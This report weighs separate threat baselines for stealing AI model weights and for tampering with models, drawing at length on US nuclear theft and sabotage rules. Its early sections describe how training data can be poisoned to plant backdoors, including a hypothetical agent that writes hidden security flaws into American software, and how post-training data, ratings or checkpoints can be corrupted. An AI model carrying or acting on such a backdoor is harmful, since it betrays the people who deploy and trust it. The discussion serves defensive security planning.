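# Separate threat baselines for stealing AI model weights and for tampering with AI models

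## Theft, tampering and the idea of a threat baseline

A threat baseline is a written description of the adversary that a defender must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979, under the name design basis threat. One describes people who want to steal nuclear material, and another describes people who want to cause a release of radiation. Companies that develop large AI models face a similar pair of dangers. Someone may steal a model by copying it, or tamper with it by making a secret or unauthorized change to the model, its code or its training data. Whether these companies should also plan against two separately described adversaries is an open question.

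An intruder with a few undetected hours inside an AI developer's network could copy the model's weights out from one server. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The intruder could instead slip documents into the data for training the next version, which is held on another server.

An intruder who copies the weights gets a working model without paying to train it. The model runs on the thief's own computers, where the developer cannot monitor or restrict its use. The developer loses exclusive control of an expensive model, and the people in danger are those the thief uses it against. The developer's customers still get the same service, because copying the weights does not change the model they use.

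An intruder who alters training data gains some control over the resulting model without stealing it, and the harm falls on the people who run and trust that model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), describes a hypothetical case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass them. The company's next coding agent then writes subtle security flaws, but only when it recognizes American software. Banks, defense contractors and government agencies install the code. The company finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell the sound code from the bad and much of it has to be rewritten. Everything in the scenario goes the attackers' way, so it isn't evidence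 of how likely such an attack is, but it shows that the victims can be several steps removed from the company that the attackers broke into.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of likely tamperers, arguing that stealing weights or using ordinary ransomware earns more for less effort. They allow for one exception, a trader who biases a model that financial firms use for market signals, but doubt that this would be worth the trouble.

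In information security terms, theft breaches confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, and tampering breaches integrity, which means keeping it unaltered. (The usual third property is availability, keeping systems running, which Banerjee and Aarne think commercial pressure already protects.) In practice theft and tampering overlap, because an adversary who wants to tamper may well steal something first. The officers in the 2028 story, for example, had to learn the secret workings of the filters before they could get their material past them.

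### Where in a model's life each attack can happen

Developers build and deploy a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text and code, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer shapes its behavior with smaller sets of examples and ratings, most of them private. In deployment, the developer puts the finished weights on servers and people start to use them. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point, so that engineers can go back to them or compare them.

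A thief therefore has weights to copy from the first checkpoint onward, though a late checkpoint is worth far more. Exfiltration means moving weights or other secrets out of the developer's systems without permission. Exfiltrating weights always requires access to a machine that holds them.

Tampering does not always require access. Its best-studied form is data poisoning, which means placing chosen material in training data to change what the model learns. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain style of code. Anyone can try to poison pre-training data by posting material on public sites and waiting for the developer to collect it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a lone security researcher did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. They call the method "spray and pray" because the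 attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect.

Post-training data is harder to reach than pretraining data but may be easier to corrupt. Attackers mostly need access to the developer's systems, but once they have it they can read the filters and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also check this data less carefully because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet. A group of outsiders could still tamper through user feedback, by coaxing bad answers out of a deployed model and giving them approving ratings, which the developer may then train on.

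An attacker can also tamper with the weights directly instead of the data. Crude changes are detectable, since weights set to zero can be found by inspection and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real model with it. For a finished model, a developer can check for this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the hash of the approved version. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare with.

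| Stage | What a thief can copy | How someone can tamper | Access that tampering needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Early checkpoints, training data, filters | Plant material on public sites; alter stored data; weaken the filters | None for public sites; the developer's systems for the rest |
| Post-training | Nearly finished checkpoints | Poison private examples; swap a checkpoint; game user ratings | The developer's systems, except for ratings |
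| Deployment | Finished weights | Swap the weights on the servers, or the standing instructions that accompany them | The developer's systems |

Access can come from a break-in or from an insider, a person who misuses authorized access, alone or for someone else. An intruder who uses stolen credentials is not an insider in this sense, although the computers may be unable to distinguish the two.

### Stolen uranium and a damaged reactor

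Nuclear regulators separated theft from sabotage because the two cause harm in different ways. Stolen uranium does little harm at the site it came from. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), thieves might want it for a nuclear explosive, a device that scatters radioactive material, or one that exposes people to radiation. All of these take further work somewhere else, so if the thieves get away, the state still has some time to find them.

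A reactor site can be a poor target for theft but a very good one for sabotage. Attackers who wreck a reactor's cooling can cause harm on the spot, without carrying anything away or even surviving. The danger comes more from the running reactor than from the fuel itself. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule it proposed in June 2026, the NRC reasons that fresh fuel is no riskier on arrival at a plant than it was on the road, and that the risk begins to grow when workers load it into the reactor. At most power plants, that fuel is also too weakly enriched for a bomb.

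Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), in *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, dates the international guidance's clearer distinction between theft and sabotage to a 1999 revision, which added a chapter on sabotage.

Copied weights resemble the stolen uranium because the harm comes later and depends on what the thief does. A tampered model is more like the damaged reactor, since it hurts the people who rely on it where it runs. The comparison is limited, though, because either AI crime can succeed without the owner's knowledge. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it does when uranium is stolen. A backdoor is useful to its maker only as long as nobody finds it, whereas a wrecked reactor is soon obvious.

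### What a threat baseline contains

A usable baseline specifies the adversary, the outcome to prevent and the confidence required. Saying only that a defender must "withstand" an adversary leaves the last two open. The NRC covers all three in one sentence when it explains its design basis threats to the public. A site must defend "with high assurance" against potential adversaries who might attempt sabotage or theft. Strictly, "design basis threat" refers only to the adversary, and regulators set the outcome and the confidence alongside it.

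The IAEA describes an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Capabilities include numbers, skills, weapons, tools, knowledge of the site and help from insiders. In *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade body, describes the adversary as a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, perhaps with an insider passing it information.

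Under IAEA guidance, planners writing a threat description must combine only traits that could plausibly occur together in one adversary. They must also ignore existing defenses when judging what an adversary could do, because an operator might later remove a fence that the baseline didn't require. The state, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for protecting against adversaries more capable than the one described.

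Two baselines can differ in any one part and agree in the others. Here is an invented developer's baseline with three variations:

| Baseline | Adversary | Outcome to prevent | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Five skilled outsiders, one employee helping | A full copy of the weights leaves the network | Defenders win 9 exercises in 10 |
| New adversary | One employee acting alone | A full copy of the weights leaves the network | Defenders win 9 exercises in 10 |
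| New outcome | Five skilled outsiders, one employee helping | An unauthorized change reaches a released model | Defenders win 9 exercises in 10 |
| New confidence | Five skilled outsiders, one employee helping | A full copy of the weights leaves the network | Defenders win 99 exercises in 100 |

The "new outcome" row matters most for AI developers. It describes the same crew, with the same tools and the same friend inside, pursuing a different goal. A developer could adopt that row as a baseline for tampering without describing a new attacker.

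The NRC's 2026 proposal would change some parts of the baseline but not others. At present, reactor owners must protect against significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prevent a release of radioactive material above set doses, from any source, partly because some new designs have no conventional core. The confidence required would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", though the NRC has held since 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice. Owners would still measure themselves against the sabotage adversary in the existing regulation, but that doesn't prove that security would stay the same. An advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package as a whole would let owners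 dramatically weaken their protection.

A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne illustrates how easy it is to misstate confidence when the outcome is a poisoned model. Anthropic researchers had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, that is some 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, roughly 287 million tokens, for enough to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of the data if the developer trains on 100 trillion tokens. The calculation extrapolates a long way, from experiments on models of up to 13 billion weights to a hypothetical model with five trillion. Even so, a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents may stop a far smaller share of attacks, and a baseline has to state its confidence about attacks.

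Whether AI developers need one threat baseline or two depends partly on whether people who would tamper with a model differ from those who would steal it in numbers, skills, tools or inside help. The two groups have different aims by definition, so that difference cannot settle the question. The IAEA allows either approach. Its sample design basis threat has separate yes-or-no lines for theft and sabotage under the same group of attackers, but the agency also lets states write separate threat statements for the two objectives. People who poison training data without accessing the developer's network have no counterpart among those who copy weights, which favors describing tamperers separately. However, most poisoning of post-training data begins with the kind of break-in a thief would need.

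The other half is about controls. A limit on how much data can leave the network does not stop a malicious document from coming in, and a fingerprint check on the weights does not detect copying. A spy service capable of both theft and tampering might therefore call for one adversary description but two sets of controls. RAND, an American research institute, has published an adversary model for weight theft with five tiers of attacker, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. Does tampering need its own adversary description, its own controls, both or neither?

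## The US nuclear rule with two threat baselines

The US rule on nuclear security sets separate threat baselines for sabotage and theft, but the attackers in the two are now nearly identical. The rule is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 73.1 for short. Paragraph (a)(1) covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear site or shipment that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. Paragraph (a)(2) covers theft or diversion of "formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material", which in practice means large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. (Diversion is the removal of material by people who are supposed to be handling it.)

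*Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), gives the current wording of both paragraphs. In both, the attackers have military training, know which equipment or rooms to target, and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. They may come as one group through one entrance, several groups through several entrances, a mixture of groups and individuals, or individuals arriving separately. An insider may help them passively by giving information, or actively by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the fight.

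Each paragraph then adds the same four items: an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyber attack. The internal threat is separate from the inside help because an employee can also act without an outside team.

The only substantive difference between the two texts concerns vehicles. Saboteurs may use land and water vehicles to bring people and equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", the parts of a plant whose equipment keeps the public safe from radiation. Thieves may use the same vehicles, but no destination is specified. The other differences are minor, and the most visible is a word missing from the theft paragraph, apparently by accident.

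### How the two descriptions came to match

The descriptions used to differ more. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the proposal that led to the current rule, printed the wording then in force beside the proposed wording. The table below compares the older texts with today's.

| Feature | Sabotage text in 2005 | Theft text in 2005 | Both texts today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | "Several persons" | "A small group" | "An adversary force", no size given |
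| Teams | Not mentioned | Able to operate as two or more teams | One or more groups, individuals, or both |
| Help from inside | One knowledgeable individual | One knowledgeable individual | "Knowledgeable inside assistance", no number given |
| Insiders acting by themselves | An insider, including any employee | An individual employee, or a conspiracy of several people | "An internal threat" |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive vehicle | Land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
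| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive vehicle | None | In a land vehicle or a boat, possibly combined with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |

The older texts listed some methods only for theft and others only for sabotage. Thieves could divide into teams, and several employees could conspire to steal. The conspirators might know the site in detail, or they might have small tools, substitute material and false documents. The last two help hide that material is missing, which is of little use to a saboteur. Only saboteurs had a vehicle bomb. Taken literally, the old wording meant guarding a reactor against one disloyal employee and a store of bomb-grade uranium against several.

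The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to the revision. The NRC reviewed its security rules and on April 29, 2003 ordered power reactors, along with the fuel plants that hold the most dangerous material, to prepare for stronger adversaries. The orders led to larger guard forces, more patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the buildings, and stricter screening of workers. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the baselines and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, several employees helping an attack, and threats from the water and the air. The final rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), added the general features of the orders to the regulation.

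The NRC added attacks by several teams to the sabotage description and vehicle bombs to the theft description. Both descriptions now also included boats and attackers willing to die. The 2005 proposal did not include cyber attacks. The NRC added them to both descriptions later, after weighing Congress's factors, public comments and information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

The NRC justified these additions by what terrorists could do after 2001, not by any likeness between thieves and saboteurs. The additions therefore seem to match because the NRC updated both lists from the same intelligence. The match also makes some practical sense, because a truck bomb can open a wall for people who will carry uranium away, and the new wording covers this by letting the bomb accompany an assault.

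The NRC changed the insider wording for a different reason. It wanted flexibility in defining the insider threat "without adding details that may be useful to an adversary", so it replaced the reference to an individual employee with "an internal threat" in both paragraphs and deleted the conspiracy clause from the theft paragraph. The new phrase can cover one or more employees, so the deletion is not evidence that the NRC stopped worrying about conspiracies to steal. But it did remove the public rule's clearest sign that theft might take more insiders than sabotage.

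### How strong an adversary the NRC chose

A baseline also needs an upper limit, because no private company can defend a site against an army. The NRC set its limit by reviewing past attacks and current intelligence, then judging how much of that threat a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle. Two disputes from the rulemaking show how much judgment this took.

In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, petitioned the NRC to make plants defend against more attackers than the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC refused to discuss its figure in public. When commenters on the proposed rule again asked for a force comparable to the 19, the agency answered in 2007 that government reports differed in how they counted the event. One official terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four coordinated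 teams. The NRC said it had considered both views in a statistical analysis of how many attackers to assume. The historical record does not settle whether the right precedent is one force of 19 or several much smaller ones, and the difference matters greatly to a guard force.

The other dispute was about aircraft. The petitioners wanted shields, which they called "beamhenge", built around reactors to stop a jumbo jet. The NRC left air attacks out of both baselines. It argued that stronger airport and airline security was the best protection, but it separately required reactor owners to prepare to limit the damage if a plane hit.

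The ceiling also excludes most of what a hostile government could do. In its proposal to revise the security rules, the NRC (2026) describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. An AI developer worried about a foreign intelligence service could copy the structure of the nuclear baselines, but would have to decide for itself how capable an adversary to plan for.

### What the non-public documents may still separate

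The regulation describes each threat only in general terms. The NRC sets out the size of the force, the specific weapons and ammunition, the vehicles and the size of the bombs in adversary characteristics documents, which it shows only to people with authorized access and a need to know. It listed two of these documents in 2005, one for radiological sabotage and one for theft and diversion. It also drafted two guides to applying the baselines. The sabotage guide contained safeguards information, a category of sensitive but unclassified material, and the theft guide was classified.

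So the NRC may still assume two different adversaries, even though the public texts match. For example, it may expect more thieves than saboteurs, or more insiders among the thieves. The existence of separate documents doesn't prove this, however. Far more sites have to plan for sabotage than for theft, so the NRC could have split the documents simply to keep classified information about weapons material from readers who didn't need it. The public record supports only the narrower finding that the two public descriptions of the adversary converged.

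The two baselines could also diverge again without any public sign. The NRC reviews the threat periodically and can revise the non-public documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the published wording. That wording gives no numbers, so it leaves a lot of room. The NRC defended the arrangement as a balance between public access and security. People who live near a nuclear plant have a right to know what kinds of attack it must withstand and to comment on the rule, but publishing the size of the attacking force or of a bomb would help someone plan an attack.

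### Which sites must meet which baseline

Even if the publicly described adversaries are the same, the two baselines differ in whom they bind, which depends partly on the material at a site. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The NRC sorts it into three categories by type, enrichment and quantity. Category I covers the formula quantities named in the theft baseline and is the most attractive to someone who wants a bomb. Category II is material of "moderate strategic significance", and Category III is of "low strategic significance".

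| Site | Sabotage baseline | Theft baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Applies | Does not apply |
| Category I fuel facility | Applies | Applies |
| Spent fuel store under a reactor owner's general license | Applies, except for boat bombs | Does not apply |
| Fuel facility with only Category II or III material | Does not apply | Does not apply; less demanding theft rules do |

A power reactor has to meet only the sabotage baseline, much as a developer that publishes its weights has to worry about tampering but not about theft of those weights. Less demanding rules, in section 73.67, cover the reactor's fresh fuel until it comes under the plant's stronger protection against sabotage. A Category I fuel facility has to meet both baselines, so its guards prepare for much the same attackers attempting either theft or sabotage.

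Different kinds of sites must prevent different outcomes, which is a reason to keep two baselines even when the adversaries match. The NRC could merge the two adversary descriptions, but it would still have to tell each kind of site which outcomes to prevent. The rule's separate paragraphs let the agency impose one duty on a reactor and two on a plant that handles bomb-grade uranium.

The rule also allows exemptions from particular items. A fuel reprocessing plant, for instance, would not have to plan for vehicles that bring saboteurs in, or for truck or boat bombs under either baseline. It would still have to plan for vehicles that thieves use, which makes sense because a thief has to carry the material away.

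Reactor owners identify target sets based on the outcome they must prevent, which is currently core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. A target set is a group of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat together to cause a release. For example, a simple reactor might have two cooling pumps and a valve that operators can open by hand if both pumps fail. Attackers would have to destroy both pumps and keep operators away from the valve, so the two pumps and the valve form one target set, and defenders succeed if they save any one of the three.

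A thief has no such combination to defeat. Each container of uranium is worth stealing by itself, and a spare container in the next room does not protect the first. Redundancy therefore defends against sabotage but not theft, so the controls differ even where the same guards face the same attackers.

### The changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. The new security rules were to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The NRC's June 2026 proposal does not change the assumed sabotage adversary, so most of its changes concern the outcome that security must prevent and the controls required.

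The dose limit that would replace the core-damage objective comes from the NRC's existing licensing rules. A reactor owner who adopted it would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if the baseline adversary can defeat it, its defeat leads irreversibly to a release above the dose limit, and the staff cannot repair the situation in time once the attackers can no longer interfere.

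The results of this analysis would decide how much security the site needs:

- If the site has no achievable target sets, and the owner can show this without counting on guards, alarms or operators, most of the reactor security rule no longer applies. Some requirements remain, including those on cybersecurity and on screening people for access.
- If the site has none only because guards, alarms or operators would intervene, the owner has to maintain those measures but can limit the security program to them.
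- If the site has any, the full rule applies.

The approach favors new designs that cool themselves or contain little that attackers could release. A plant that passes the strictest version of the test would also no longer have to give workers psychological assessments or run a full training program in spotting suspicious behavior. The reasoning is that an insider at such a plant could not sabotage anything that would seriously endanger the public. For AI developers, the idea is more useful than any of the figures in the rule because it ties security requirements to the harm an adversary could cause.

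Owners of reactors that need guards would have more freedom in how they use them. The proposal would drop the current minimum of ten armed responders at a site and let each owner determine how many the site's defense requires. Owners could also rely partly or wholly on the police or other armed responders from outside, though relying on them wholly would require the NRC's prior approval. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each member of a shift would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The site would still have to hold at least one such exercise a year.

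Spent fuel stores could opt out of the sabotage baseline entirely if they are outside the protected area of a working reactor, or at a closed reactor where all the fuel is in dry storage. The NRC argues that fuel in sturdy casks, with no working reactor beside it, poses a much smaller risk.

The proposal would loosen some rules on theft but tighten those for Category II material, which date from 1979. After 2001 the NRC ordered extra protection at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material, but no fuel facility then held Category II. Only research and other non-power reactors did, and the NRC dealt with them through individual letters. The gap matters more now because many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Category II sites covered by the new objectives would have to detect a theft promptly,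 whereas the existing standard is "early" detection. They would also have to keep the material in a controlled area and be able to delay a bulk theft.

These sites would get stronger controls but no threat baseline of their own. The theft baseline in 10 CFR 73.1 covers only formula quantities, so a Category II facility would have to delay thieves whom the rule does not describe. The NRC says that existing licensees already meet the new objectives through their approved security plans, so the change would mainly affect new licensees.

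At Category I facilities, by contrast, the proposal would relax the training requirements. Security exercises would fall from four a year to at most three. Every shift would take part in at least two tactical drills a year, one of them against a mock adversary team, but in a full mock attack only once every three years. The NRC wants to bring these facilities into line with power reactors and argues that guards would keep their skills through other annual training. That may be true, but these are the sites where guards have to be ready for both theft and sabotage, and they would get less practice at preventing either.

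### The case for the changes and the case against

In a press release (NRC, 2026), the agency's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said its security rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The proposal gives more specific reasons, including new reactor designs, cameras and sensors that can now do work that once required bright lighting and cleared ground, and mature training programs for guards. The NRC also expects the whole package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. The package includes changes to drug testing and working hours, so the estimate does not show how much owners would save on guards.

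Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the whole point is to save owners money. His organization objects that the new objective would excuse security forces from preventing attacks that cause severe damage and release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC replies, in effect, that existing reactors would meet the dose limit by continuing to prevent core damage. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because existing owners could choose the new objective and its looser methods, which would give the public a weaker guarantee against the same adversary. If an attack wrecked the core but most of the radiation stayed inside the containment building, the security force would have failed under the present objective but could have succeeded under the new one.

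The group also warns that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who have other emergencies to handle and are not trained to fight modern terrorists. Its statement does not mention the requirement for prior NRC approval. That requirement is a safeguard, but its strength would depend on how readily the NRC gave approval. Lyman adds that the agency recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which was created after the September 11 attacks.

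The critics and the NRC agree on theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the stronger protection of HALEU a bright spot, since terrorists could find the material useful for a weapon. The group thus considers the same proposal too weak on sabotage but an improvement on theft, a distinction that would be harder to express if the rules treated the two as a single problem.

Until now the NRC has tested power plants' defenses by leading mock attacks on them. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners voted in April, in a separate decision, to phase out the agency's leading role by 2028. Plant owners will then run the exercises while the NRC observes. An owner who both designs the defense and directs the test has an interest in passing, so the observers will have to judge whether the mock attackers were as capable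 as those described in the baseline.

The proposed security rule was not yet final in early December 2026. The executive order had given the NRC 18 months, until November 23, as Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. In February the NRC had scheduled the final security rule for that day. Public comments closed on July 27. By September 1 the expected date had slipped to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In October the agency finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which lets applicants for reactor licenses reuse test data from government demonstration projects, as gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported for the trade site ISSSource. Reactor owners still have to prevent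 core damage and keep at least ten armed responders.

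## Stopping a thief and stopping a saboteur at nuclear sites

Two teams with the same weapons, training and inside help can require quite different defenses, because a thief has to get into a site and out again, while a saboteur only has to get in. Guards have extra time and extra places to stop a thief on the way out, but they have to stop a saboteur before he destroys equipment such as a pump. The NRC's descriptions of the two adversaries are now nearly identical, so the thief's need to escape explains much of how protection against theft still differs from protection against sabotage.

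### Denial and containment

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories and writes its own security rules for them. It has long used two terms for what guards and barriers should achieve: denial, which means keeping an adversary from reaching the target, and containment, which means keeping an adversary who has reached it from getting away.

DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft of requirements for its contractors, explained when to use containment and when to use denial. Containment was for stopping a thief from removing Category II or better material that could be combined into a Category I quantity (DOE calls this accumulation "roll-up"). Denial was for places where access alone was too dangerous, because an intruder could scatter nuclear material, set off a detonation or assemble a crude bomb on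 the spot. The draft also called for denial where access created an unacceptable risk of Category I theft.

So denial covers more than sabotage. Guards waiting at the gate would not stop someone who can build a bomb inside the vault, because that person has no need to leave. Still, the two terms roughly match the two crimes, and the draft's last resorts match them more closely. Guards had to pursue thieves who got away and recover the material, whereas the site could only limit the consequences of successful sabotage.

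The terms "denial" and "recovery" are still in use. PHMSA, the agency that regulates hazardous shipments, lists both among the jobs of DOE's guards in its comparison of federal transport security rules, *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026).

The IAEA separates theft from sabotage by their consequences. Its main recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 (2011), tell states to base their requirements on the consequences of each. The agency's guide to threat assessment advises states to consider a design basis threat specifically for theft of the most dangerous category of material, and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. The IAEA grades theft by the type and amount of material, and sabotage by the expected release. A note to the guide's sample threat description adds that a state may specify whether it means a single theft or a "protracted" one, carried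 out a little at a time, but there is no such option for sabotage.

The IAEA is now revising the 2011 recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, has argued that the new version should keep pace with security practice outside the nuclear industry (NTI, 2026).

### Ten minutes at an invented site

Suppose attackers trip a sensor at a site's fence at minute 0 and reach the target at minute 4. Saboteurs need one more minute to destroy it, so they finish at minute 5. Thieves have to pick up the material and carry it out, so they would leave the site at minute 10. Guards arrive at minute 7, which is early enough to catch the thieves but two minutes too late to stop the saboteurs. The fence, the sensor, the guards and the attackers' skills are the same in both cases.

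Security engineers usually summarize a defense with a short formula:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means guards confront the attackers before they finish. Neutralization means the guards then defeat them by killing, capturing or driving them off.

The probability of interruption depends on an alarm sounding early enough for guards to respond, which takes seven minutes at this site. Thieves finish 10 minutes after reaching the fence, so any alarm in the first three minutes is useful. Saboteurs finish after five minutes, so an alarm would have to sound two minutes before they reached the fence.

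Suppose the fence sensor detects 80% of attackers, and a second sensor, on an inner door they reach at minute 2, detects half of those the fence sensor missed. Guards who arrive in time win 80% of their fights. Guards can reach thieves in time after a detection by either sensor, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, and effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Saboteurs finish before guards can arrive, even if the fence sensor detects them, so the probability of interruption is zero and effectiveness is zero regardless of the guards' win rate.

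The owner could spend money on this problem in several ways:

| Change | Guards arrive | Sabotage finished | Thieves off site | Effectiveness against sabotage | Effectiveness against theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minute 7 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Extra sensor, also 80% reliable, three minutes outside the fence | Minute 4, if it works | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
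| Steel door just before the target, adding three minutes | Minute 7 | Minute 8 | Minute 13 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Barrier on the way out, adding three minutes | Minute 7 | Minute 5 | Minute 13 | 0 | 0.72 |

The extra sensor and the steel door both turn a hopeless defense against sabotage into a fair one. The exit barrier, whose nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a limit on outgoing data, doesn't help against sabotage. If the steel door were outside the first sensor, attackers could spend three minutes cutting through it before anyone knew they were there.

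The exit barrier adds no protection in the table, even against theft, only because the calculation treats the times as exact. In practice, guards get delayed and attackers make mistakes. If the gap between the guards' arrival and the attackers' finish is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, guards with an average margin of three minutes arrive in time about 98% of the time, and guards with a one-minute margin only about 75%. The steel door's 0.64 against sabotage then drops to about 0.48. Longer delays can therefore be worth adding even when the guards already arrive in time under the simple calculation.

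The IAEA guide asks planners for the same kinds of inputs: likely routes, the time needed to get through each barrier, and the chance of detecting attackers who may try to trick the sensors. It applies this analysis to computer security as well as walls. It says a cyber attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, but could disable the alarms or slow the response. At the invented site, hackers who delayed the fence alarm by four minutes would push the guards' arrival to minute 11 and let the thieves escape too, unless the thieves were detected at the inner door.

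Besides walls and doors, the delay measures in DOE's 1997 draft included sticky foam, pop-up barriers and "cold smoke", which hides the target.

### Controls against theft

The timeline assumes an attack that sets off alarms. An employee who works with the material every day may never trip a sensor, so nuclear sites also count what they have. Material accounting means recording and measuring nuclear material so that the owner can tell if any has gone. The basic sum is the same as a shop's stock check:

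missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a workshop starts the month with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If staff measure 108.8, then 1.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Dust in the pipes, a badly calibrated scale or a thief could each explain the gap. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of half a kilogram, a gap of 1.2 kilograms is large enough to investigate, but a loss of 60 grams couldn't be distinguished from measurement error.

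DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the order that now governs security at most of its sites, requires measurements precise enough to detect theft. Each site must divide its operations into areas with separate accounts, so that staff can trace a discrepancy to a particular area. Inventories must check that material is in its recorded location, and planners must consider whether a thief could leave a substitute behind. The order also requires faster controls than inventories, including surveillance of the material and radiation detectors at exits.

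Exit searches matter far more for theft than for sabotage because they are meant to find stolen uranium. Entry searches can find a saboteur's explosives or a thief's tools. *HALEU Security* (Harris, 2021), by an NRC program manager, lists random searches of people entering and "enhanced" searches of people leaving among possible extra measures for sites with HALEU, the more highly enriched reactor fuel.

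The NRC's aims for Category II material already include helping to find and recover any that goes missing. In *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, a Sandia National Laboratories study for DOE, Horowitz (2025) considers plants that would extract plutonium and uranium from used fuel. He suggests that if such a plant held large but moderately diluted amounts, the objective could be to detect a theft quickly enough for local police to recover the material. Dilution gives the police time because thieves would have to carry more material and do more chemical processing. Police could not recover a radioactive plume released by a saboteur.

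Radiation can also protect material from thieves. NRC rules drop some irradiated fuel by one category if its unshielded dose rate is more than 1 gray per hour at one meter. (A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation.) But Horowitz reports that the NRC's staff concluded in 2015 that this level was probably too low to count as a security feature, since thieves might complete the theft before they collapsed. A 2005 Oak Ridge study that he cites estimated that even 100 grays per hour would take about half an hour to incapacitate someone. The thieves at the invented site would carry the material for no more than six minutes. At 100 grays per hour, they would absorb around 10 grays, which would very probably kill them within weeks but might not stop them from leaving the site with the material.

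The same radiation makes the material more harmful if it is scattered. Horowitz notes that sufficiently radioactive material might be exempt from the theft rules but still need protection against sabotage. He lists how to combine the two sets of requirements as an unresolved question for these plants.

### Controls against sabotage

To protect against sabotage, a site has to know which equipment public safety depends on. Engineers work this out through vital area identification. They start from the site's target sets, mark the room that holds each piece of equipment, and look for the smallest set of rooms that attackers would have to enter in every case.

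Suppose attackers can cause a radioactive release from a reactor in two ways. They can destroy one pump in room 1, another in room 2 and a backup valve in room 3. Or they can destroy the switchgear in room 2 and an emergency generator in room 4. Both attacks require destroying equipment in room 2, so defending that room is enough to prevent a release. If room 2 is hard to defend, the site could instead defend room 4 together with either room 1 or room 3.

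Redundant safety systems protect against sabotage only if they are physically separate. If two pumps share a room, the second can take over when a bearing wears out in the first, but one bomb could destroy both.

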